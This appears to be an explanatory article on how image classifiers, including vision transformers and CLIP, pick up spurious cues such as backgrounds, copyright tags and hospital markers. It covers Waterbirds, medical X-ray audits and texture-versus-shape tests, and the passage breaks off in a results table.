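# Spurious cues in image classifiers: how attention heads pick them up, and what follows for generalisation and fairness

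## What spurious cues are and how attention heads read an image

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as waterbird and landbird. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled pictures. These pictures show more than the labelled object. Pictures of ducks often include ponds, for example, so a network can learn to rely on the pond as well as the duck. It will then do well on most pictures of ducks but badly on a picture of a duck in a forest.

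A spurious cue can be the background or something else in the picture. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a model whose accuracy on the class "baby pacifier" depended on whether the picture showed a baby's face. The cue can also be a trait of a person, such as gender. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained hair-colour classifiers on celebrity faces. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men, so a classifier loses little accuracy by labelling every man's hair dark.

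A *spurious cue* is an image feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make the label true, and may not correlate with it elsewhere. A *core feature* belongs to the labelled thing itself, as webbed feet belong to a duck. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) models an image as $x = \rho(z^{inv}, z^{e})$, where $z^{inv}$ is the core features, $z^{e}$ is the features that vary with the surroundings, and $\rho$ is the process that turns both into pixels. The classifier receives only $x$, and nothing in the pixels marks which features are core.

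### When the background is evidence

Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (2021), which describes a large set of wildlife photographs with one species label each, gives the example of a bee pollinating a flower. Either species could be the right label, and the other would then be context.

Whether a cue is spurious also depends on where the model will be used. The hard cases are those in which the background is informative. Suppose a photograph shows a small dark bird far out over the open sea, too distant for its bill or feet to be visible. A naturalist who answers "seabird" is rightly using the water as evidence, because forest birds seldom turn up there. The water is also legitimate evidence in an app for people who photograph wild birds, even though it isn't part of the bird, but it may be useless in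 a program that sorts pictures of captive birds or edited pictures. Nobody can tell from the training set alone which case applies, so someone has to state the task and the expected *distribution shift*, which is the difference between the training data and the data on which the model will run.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built with a known spurious cue, the background. They cut birds out of photographs from one existing collection, using the exact outline supplied with each photograph, and pasted them onto scenes from another. Seabirds such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, count as waterbirds; all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on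 water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The validation and test sets split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds.

A *group* is the set of images that share one label and one value of the cue, so Waterbirds has four groups. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images, with 56 in the smallest group. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding such groups automatically, gives the other group sizes, which agree with the total and the 95% rule.

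| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of a classifier that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for a water background and "landbird" for a land background. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. On the test set, it is right on 2,897 of 5,794 images, exactly half.

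This drop doesn't show up in published averages because of an unusual convention. Sagawa and colleagues compute accuracy in each test group, then weight the groups by their share of the *training* set, so the background-only classifier would still have an "average test accuracy" of 95%. This is why researchers are interested in *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst, which is zero for the background-only classifier.

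*Standard training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, chooses the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the average error over all training images as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. With $n$ = 4,795, the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the terms. Sagawa and colleagues used this method to train a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image. It classified all the training images correctly, including those 56. On the test set its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group, a failure that could not be seen from its perfect training accuracy in all four groups. A network with these scores clearly uses the bird as well as the background.

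Evidence that is sound in the training set can mislead in the test set. In the training set, a land background is 19 times as common behind a landbird as behind a waterbird (95% against 5%). Suppose that a bird's appearance favours "waterbird" by 10 to 1, that it stands in a forest, and, for simplicity, that both labels are equally common. Someone reasoning correctly from the training set alone would multiply the two pieces of evidence and answer "landbird", at odds of 19 to 10. In the test set, forests are as common behind waterbirds as behind landbirds, so the factor of 19 no longer applies and the odds should stay at 10 to 1 for "waterbird".

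*MaskTune* (2022) reports two faults in Waterbirds: some of the pasted-on scenes already contained birds, and some landbird species are labelled as waterbirds because their names resemble waterbird names. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) counts three mislabelled species. On a repaired version of the dataset, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% in the *MaskTune* experiments, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had published. The whole gain can't be credited to the repairs, because the *ExMap* experiments, also with a ResNet-50, gave 76.8% on a dataset with the original counts. Training settings alone evidently move the figure by more than fifteen points. A worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is therefore meaningful mainly in comparison with others from the same laboratory and the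 same version of the data.

### Inside a vision transformer

A *vision transformer* (ViT) starts by cutting an image into square patches. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted the transformer from language processing, where it handles text as a sequence of units called tokens, and changed as little of it as they could. Image patches take the place of words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers (three colour values for each of 256 pixels) and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce a vector, the patch's token. It then adds a learned vector for the patch's position, which would otherwise be lost.

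The network adds one more token at the front, the *class token*, which starts as the same learned vector for every image. Its final state summarises the image, and the network computes its answer from that state alone.

The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers. ViT-Base, the smallest model in the paper, has 12. Each layer has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, followed by a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that transforms each token separately. The attention step contains several *attention heads* working in parallel. ViT-Base has 12 heads per layer, 144 in total, and the two larger models have 16 per layer.

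A head turns each token into three shorter vectors by means of three learned matrices. They are called the query, the key and the value, and in ViT-Base each has 64 numbers. For the class token, the head takes its query $q$ and multiplies it with the key $k_i$ of every token $i$, its own included. The dot product is a score for how well the two match. The head divides the scores by $\sqrt{D_h}$, where $D_h$ is the length of a key, and passes them through a function called softmax:

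$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_{j=0}^{N}\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h})}$$

The result $\alpha_i$ is the *attention weight* of token $i$. If there were only three tokens, with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A head's weights always add up to one, even when the picture contains nothing useful for that head. No weight is exactly zero, so every head puts some weight on every patch, including patches of water and sky.

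The weights fix how much the head takes from each token. What it takes is a separate matter. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights, and a further learned matrix turns the combined results of all the heads back into a vector of full length. That last matrix falls into blocks, one per head, so the layer's output is simply the sum of what the heads produce individually. For each head one can multiply its value matrix and its output block together into a single *value-output matrix* $W_{VO}$. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use this to write the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ at the class token as

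$$o^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

where $z_i^{l-1}$ is the state of token $i$ after the previous layer, $i = 0$ is the class token, and $N$ is the number of patches.

In this formula, a patch can have a large weight and still add almost nothing if $W_{VO}$ maps its token to a vector near zero. After the first layer, the token $z_i$ also contains information from other patches, which earlier heads have mixed in. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which heads gather information and found that some heads in the lowest layers draw on most of the image, while others draw on nearby patches. By the middle of the network, a token at the position of a duck's wing may therefore hold a fair amount of information about the lake.

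Each step of a layer adds its output to the token instead of replacing it. Engineers call this a residual connection, and it means that the final class token is a running sum:

$$z_0^{L} = z_0^{0} + \sum_{l,h} o^{l,h} + \sum_{l} m^{l}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $m^{l}$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$ at the class token. The equation leaves out some rescaling steps, which Gandelsman and colleagues treat separately. The term $o^{l,h}$, carried through to the final image representation, is the head's *direct contribution*. It excludes the head's indirect influence through later layers, which take the head's output as part of their input.

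### How CLIP classifies with text

An ordinary vision transformer ends in a layer, trained on labelled images, that converts the class token into one score per class. CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not need this layer. It has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space. CLIP is trained on batches of images with their captions, and training moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, measures how close they are.

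To classify a picture, the user writes a sentence for each class, say "An image of a waterbird" and "An image of a landbird". The text encoder turns the sentences into vectors, and the class whose sentence lies closest to the picture wins. With two classes the outcome depends only on the sign of

$$M_{image}(x) \cdot (u_{water} - u_{land})$$

where $M_{image}(x)$ is the vector of the picture and the $u$ are the text vectors scaled to length one. Nothing in this procedure confines the comparison to the bird. If the vector for "waterbird" lies nearer to lakes than the vector for "landbird" does, a lake in the picture raises the waterbird score. And since the image vector is a sum over components, so is the score, which is what lets Gandelsman and colleagues trace it to single heads.

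### Attending, encoding and relying

Papers on spurious cues often conflate three claims: that a head *attends* to the cue, that it *encodes* the cue, and that the model *relies* on it. Any of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own test.

A head attends to a cue if it puts more weight on the patches that show the cue than it would by spreading its weight evenly. For example, if the background fills 150 of 196 patches, a head that spreads its weight evenly over all 197 tokens puts 76% on the background, so a measurement of 76% shows no preference. It also helps to move the cue and see whether the weight follows, because a head can put more weight on the edge of the image whatever is there. The bird outlines in Waterbirds make it easy to count the patches that show background.

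A head encodes a cue if its output carries information about that cue. The usual test is to train a simple classifier to predict the cue, here water or land, from the output vector, and then try it on new images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Without this balance, a head that carried information only about the bird would score well, because the kind of bird predicts the background 95% of the time in the Waterbirds training set. Gandelsman and colleagues test encoding in CLIP differently, by comparing a head's output with the vectors of many short descriptions and looking for the ones that best account for how the output varies between images.

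A model relies on a cue if its answer changes when the cue changes and the object stays the same. To test this, Ghosal and colleagues pasted the same bird onto a water scene and a land scene, made 11,788 such pairs, and counted how often a model that had classified one picture correctly gave the same answer for the other. A ViT-Base model pretrained on a large dataset was consistent for 93.9% of pairs. DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on about a tenth as many images, altered in different ways, was consistent for 71.9%. The number of pairs equals the total number of birds in the Waterbirds training, validation and test sets, so the pairs probably include birds from the training set, and both figures may overstate how consistent the models are on new birds.

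The paper also prints maps of the most attended patches, which fall on the bird's claws, beak and colouring. This is somewhat reassuring, but no one could have predicted from the maps that the answer would flip for about 6% of pairs, or for 28%.

The formula for a head's output shows how the three come apart:

- A head attends without encoding when its value-output matrix discards what distinguishes water from land.
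- It encodes without attending when it takes its information about the lake from the token on the duck's wing.
- It encodes a cue on which the model does not rely when the information lies in a direction that the final step ignores. In CLIP that is any direction at right angles to $u_{water} - u_{land}$, provided that no later layer turns it into something else.

Testing whether a particular head contributes to a classifier's reliance on the background requires another experiment, in which the researcher interferes with the head. One method is *mean ablation*, which replaces the head's output with its average over many images, so that the output carries no information about the current image. A drop in accuracy afterwards shows only that the head was useful. If swapping the background now changes fewer answers than before, that is evidence that the head contributed to the reliance. If it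 changes just as many, the result is ambiguous, because other heads may carry the same information.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, Bahador (2025) writes that "attention heads can also latch onto spurious cues", such as background textures, which then lead to biased or unreliable decisions. Bahador makes this claim in the introduction and credits it to a 2024 paper by O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan. It is not a finding of Bahador's own experiment, which concerns the location of chirps in synthetic spectrograms.

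"Latch onto" could mean attending to a cue or encoding it, while the part about decisions claims that the model relies on it. On a weak reading, the sentence follows almost directly from the architecture. The class token starts out the same for every image, and only attention moves information between tokens, so if a vision transformer's prediction depends on the background, some head must have moved information about the background into that token. On a strong reading, particular heads specialise in the cue and the model's wrong predictions depend on those heads. The architecture does not guarantee this, and attention maps alone cannot establish it.

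## Cases found by auditing trained classifiers

Auditors found many spurious cues only when they examined how a classifier that already performed well reached its answers. Such an audit often starts with a *heatmap*, which marks the regions of a picture that contributed most to the classifier's score. If the marked regions are unrelated to the object, the auditor can edit them and record whether the answer changes. Some audits stop at the heatmap, but only the editing tests whether the classifier relies on those regions.

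### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that people around 1900 believed could count, although it was really responding to its master's body language. The researchers compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that turns small local patterns into a long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to the list. They did about equally well on horses, with an average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above the rest) of 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

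The heatmaps came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It works backwards from the score $f(x)$ and divides it among the pixels, so that the shares $R_p$ add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The largest shares fell on the horse and its rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they often fell on the lower left corner of the picture, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag in both the training set and the test set, so the test score did not reveal the problem. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the pictures were crawled automatically from Flickr and that neither the organisers nor the contestants noticed the tags for many years.

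Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. The Fisher vector classifier therefore relied on the tag in the strict sense. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network. The edits cover only a handful of pictures, but across the test set the Fisher vector classifier also recognised clearly more of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones.

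The tag can't account for the whole score, since four fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps by similarity, they found four patterns: the horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and the hurdles of show jumping. They write that the classifier relied mainly on the tag, which can only be true of the tagged pictures. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later used a network that yields many heatmaps for one picture, and reported that 95% of them marked the tag as important. This adds to the heatmap evidence, which is weaker than the result of cutting the tag out.

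The deep network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels, which for aeroplanes usually meant strips of plain blue. The grouped heatmaps showed that the network used these strips as evidence for "aeroplane". To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues padded the pictures in other ways. Random noise lowered the average aeroplane score most, and sky-blue padding lowered it least. On pictures without an aeroplane, padding in a suitable plain colour raised the score. They reported that the network did not depend on the padding to recognise most aeroplanes, so the padding affected its scores more than its final classifications.

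In their data, both classifiers found more of the horses in pictures with hurdles. Both may have relied on the hurdles, though the deep network's heatmaps fell on the horses and the riders' knees. Photographers also tend to take jumping horses from the front, which could explain the difference. Pictures that share a cue usually share other things too, so a difference in accuracy between groups of pictures doesn't show which of them caused it.

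### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

Some cues are spread over the whole image and can't be cut out as easily as a copyright tag, so an auditor has to work differently. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to detect signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

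They measured performance by the *AUC*, the probability that the network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images, 0.695 at Mount Sinai and 0.725 in Indiana. A network trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there, 0.717 at NIH and 0.756 in Indiana. Only the drops between NIH and Mount Sinai were statistically significant, but just 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so a real drop there would have been hard to detect.

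A network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital. The AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. If pneumonia is as common in the test images as in the full data, then in nearly three quarters of the pooled pairs the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A network can order these pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital, which raises the pooled figure. When Zech and colleagues ranked the images solely by their hospital's pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.861.

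Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network didn't need the token. When the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

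Another network identified whether an image came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers found out why only afterwards, by inspecting the images manually. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a network built for one hospital could use these image differences to predict pneumonia.

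A network can learn to identify the hospital from an image, so the image contains that information, but a pneumonia network might not use it. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every dataset, and the datasets differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals.

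| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new images from the same two hospitals. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, even though nobody altered that cue in any image. The decline in Indiana fits the same explanation but is much less certain, because the confidence intervals there are wide and overlap.

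The drops between the real hospitals are harder to interpret. Zech and colleagues note that they labelled a Mount Sinai image positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser rule than the one used for the other two sources. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a different definition of pneumonia rather than a spurious cue.

### COVID-19 detectors

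In 2020 many groups announced networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also distinguished the labels. Such datasets had no counterexamples to the link between source and label, unlike the Waterbirds training set, which has 56 images of waterbirds on land.

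DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did not examine the published networks themselves. They trained their own by the published recipes, using a convolutional network called DenseNet-121. Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative images from NIH with 408 positive images that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites. The second came from the region of Valencia in Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several. (They left out some of these images, such as side views, before training.)

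Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on the Valencia images. Networks trained on the Valencia images also did badly on the first dataset. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Valencia data to be safer because the positive and negative images came from one region and one research team.

They considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models might be less prone to learn spurious cues, but the drop was no smaller with an older network, AlexNet, or with a linear classifier on fixed features. The labels might also have meant different things, because images in journal articles probably show obvious disease while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when they counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

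Heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the letters that indicate left and right, arrows drawn on the images, the image edges and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a second kind of network to redraw negative images so that they looked positive, and the reverse. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed left-right markers and altered the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the redrawn images the opposite label. Because the lungs and the markers changed together, we can't tell from this result which of them mattered.

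The clearest tests changed one thing at a time. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image (a log-odds change of −5.63) and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one (+13.85). As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that none of these swaps changed the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and that four changed the negative image's score as much. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders up into the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in the positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the cues can change a score greatly, but not how often the cues determine the classification.

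DeGrave and colleagues also argue that testing a classifier at a new hospital can't rule out reliance on spurious cues, because some cues carry over. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, at hospitals that contributed no training images. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex in both the training and test data, a classifier can use sex to improve its predictions in both. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. The argument is plausible, but the "minority" is an inference. Half of the performance disappeared at the new hospitals, and DeGrave and colleagues did not measure how much of the other half depended on such cues.

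### Traces of treatment

Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warned that a classifier might learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. Patients arriving at an emergency department don't have a drain yet, so such a classifier would miss the people who need a diagnosis. Testing it on stored X-rays from another hospital would not reveal the fault, because hospitals everywhere use drains.

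*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) examines labels such as "lung cancer" that cover several visibly different conditions, where a good average can hide poor results on one of them. It reports differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) investigates chest drains as a shortcut in two large public collections of chest X-rays, and reports that performance fell when the images with drains were left out. It also lists pen marks on photographs of skin lesions as a known shortcut. A doctor may well draw around a mole because it looks suspicious, so the ink predicts the diagnosis.

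The result for drains is suggestive but weaker than the result for the copyright tag. Patients with a drain differ from patients without one in other ways, including how large the collapse is, so the images without drains may simply be harder to classify. The hurdles in the horse pictures caused the same kind of confusion. A stricter test would be to erase the drain from an X-ray, leave the lung unchanged and check whether the classifier's answer changes.

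### Deleting patches from a vision transformer

Editing images by hand is slow, and when an auditor covers part of a picture with a grey square to remove information, the classifier may respond to the square itself. Vision transformers can process any number of tokens, so Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, delete a patch's token instead of covering the patch. In their examples, a convolutional network mistook a partly masked panda for a soccer ball and a partly masked corgi for a doormat, while vision transformers still classified the same pictures correctly with those patches deleted.

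The method removes one patch at a time. Let $\hat{y}$ be the model's confidence in the correct class when it receives all 196 patches, and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ its confidence without patch $k$. The influence of the patch is

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

A full map for one picture takes 197 runs of the model. Kang and colleagues then use the rectangles that human annotators have drawn around the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The set $B_{in}$ contains the patches inside the rectangle and $B_{out}$ the patches outside it. They compute two ratios, the average and the maximum *token spuriosity index*:

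$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\frac{1}{n_{out}}\sum_{i \in B_{out}} \Delta_i}{\frac{1}{n_{in}}\sum_{i \in B_{in}} \Delta_i} \qquad\qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{i \in B_{out}} \Delta_i}{\max_{i \in B_{in}} \Delta_i}$$

A value above 1 means that the patches outside the rectangle had more influence than those inside. Suppose a duck fills 40 patches, and deleting one of them lowers the confidence by 0.02 on average and by 0.05 at most. Outside the rectangle, deleting the one patch that contains a watermark lowers the confidence by 0.10, and deleting any of the other 155 has no effect. The M-TSI is then 0.10/0.05 = 2, while the A-TSI is about 0.03. This is why Kang and colleagues prefer the M-TSI for finding small, strong cues.

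They applied the method to three models with the same architecture, ViT-Base, but different training. One learned from labelled pictures in the usual way. The other two began with *self-supervised* training, which needs no labels: in DINO one copy of the network learns to match the output of another, and in MAE the network learns to fill in missing parts of a picture. Kang and colleagues left out 11,221 validation pictures in which the rectangle covered almost everything. All three models classified 26,317 of the remaining pictures correctly, with these average scores:

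| Training | M-TSI, all pictures | M-TSI, objects of 1–40 patches | M-TSI, objects of 121–160 patches | A-TSI, all pictures | A-TSI, objects of 1–40 patches | A-TSI, objects of 121–160 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

DINO has the lowest score in every column, so the way a model learns can change how much it depends on an object's surroundings. Kang and colleagues suspect that DINO's matching procedure passes on mainly robust features. But with only one trained model per method, it's hard to separate the effect of the method from other differences between the three training runs.

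For small objects the M-TSI is high and the A-TSI is low, and for large objects the reverse is true. Kang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the M-TSI is better at detecting spurious cues around small objects. The pattern may partly result from how much of the image the object fills. If an object fills 10 of the 196 patches and influence is scattered at random, the most influential patch will lie outside the rectangle 95% of the time. A high M-TSI for a small object is therefore weak evidence of a spurious cue.

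They also report that scores are generally higher for pictures that at least one model got wrong. On average, the M-TSI supports this, rising from 0.64 to 0.94 for the model trained on labelled pictures. But that model's A-TSI falls slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51, and MAE's falls from 0.61 to 0.49. For the largest objects, both models' M-TSI is also lower on the pictures that caused errors. The link between errors and outside influence is reasonably clear only for small objects and for DINO.

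Among the correctly classified pictures, space bar, puck and ping-pong ball have the three highest average M-TSI values for every model, ranging from 2.56 to 4.99. Rapeseed is also in the top ten for all three models, and geyser, alp and several ball sports are in the top ten for two. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring pictures to find out why. Some objects are tiny, and a ping-pong ball may fill a single patch. Pictures of sports usually contain people, and the models respond to them. The annotator drew the rectangle around a few plants in one rapeseed picture and around the whole field in another. ImageNet also has separate classes for "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard" with almost identical pictures.

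Only some of these cues are spurious. A player's uniform is a spurious cue for a rugby ball, but the keyboard around a space bar is good evidence for the label, and the rest of a rapeseed field is more rapeseed. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the index measures influence from outside a rectangle, and they have not checked it against pictures with known spurious cues.

The method again found watermarks in some ImageNet pictures, where the most influential patches covered the watermark instead of the object. Kang and colleagues show examples but give no count. They also fine-tuned the three models to classify breast masses in mammograms. In the high-scoring examples, the models gave weight to tissue outside the breast, such as chest fat. Nobody edited the cue in these images, but deleting a patch is an intervention, so the evidence is better than an ordinary heatmap. However, the deletion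 changes the model's confidence and not necessarily its answer.

Another weakness is that the method deletes only one patch at a time. If a lake covers 100 patches, removing one leaves 99 that carry the same information, so the confidence may hardly change, and a transformer that relied entirely on the water could still get a low score. The method therefore works well for watermarks but poorly for backgrounds like those in Waterbirds.

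### Two stories that are not audits

Another example that often appears in lectures and articles is the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who presented it in 2016, made a bad classifier on purpose by choosing training pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They wanted to find out whether people would notice the fault after seeing an explanation of the classifier's answers. The example shows that a classifier can learn such a rule from suitable pictures, but not that anyone had trained one by accident. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless lists it beside the copyright tag as a similar case.

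Another story is about an army that trained a neural network to detect tanks. The network seemed to work perfectly until somebody realised that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so it had learned to recognise the weather. The details vary between tellings, and nobody has traced the story to a published experiment. It may have some basis in fact, but it isn't a documented case, and the horse pictures show the same problem with data that anyone can check.

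### What audits miss

Most audits find a cue because somebody suspected it or happened to see it. Hospitals often check a classifier by comparing its accuracy across recorded attributes such as age, sex or scanner. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that this can't reveal faults that depend on unrecorded properties of the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise notes that the failures that matter to patients don't always correspond to the records developers have. The reversed colours at Mount Sinai were one such unrecorded property until Zech and colleagues looked at the images.

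Specialised tools can also miss cues they were not designed to detect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that screen COVID-19 X-ray collections for differences in contrast and sharpness. In their qualifying tests, these networks scored close to chance on one dataset (AUCs of 0.49 to 0.56) and perfectly when the shortcut was present. They apparently detect those two cues very well, but a clean result does not rule out others, such as left-right markers or shoulder position.

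Alternatively, a program can group the images on which a classifier fails and then look for what they have in common. Such programs usually group images by the network's internal representation. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that training encourages a network to discard irrelevant variation, so the property that causes the failures may be missing from the representation.

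These studies cannot show how common reliance on spurious cues is. Auditors choose models and datasets that look suspicious, and a striking cue is probably easier to publish than a null result. DeGrave and colleagues chose a way of collecting data that made spurious cues almost inevitable. Kang and colleagues covered tens of thousands of pictures but only three ImageNet models, all trained with methods from 2022 or earlier. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to run the same tests on a representative sample of the classifiers in use, including tests for cues that nobody yet suspects.

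An audit that finds no spurious cues may also have missed some. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the deep network's heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes and did not notice that the network used the padding around aeroplanes. They found this only after a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

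## Tests that separate the object from its background or texture

Auditors could not tell whether their classifiers relied on the hurdles and chest drains themselves or on something that appeared with them. Researchers can settle such questions by changing the cue while keeping the object the same, so that the object can't explain a change in the classifier's answer. Testing thousands of pictures this way also shows how often the answer changes, which a few edited X-rays can't show.

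The editing in these tests may itself cause classification errors, because an object pasted onto a new background has rough edges and the wrong lighting. A good experiment therefore includes a control in which the researcher edits the picture just as heavily but keeps the cue in agreement with the label.

### Texture against shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which used style transfer to repaint one picture with the surface pattern of another. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.) One of the resulting images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 classified the original photograph as a tabby cat but the repainted one as an Indian elephant.

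They started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, and kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Combining the two sets gave 1,280 images, 80 for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. Volunteers saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons.

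| | Answered with the shape | Answered with the texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
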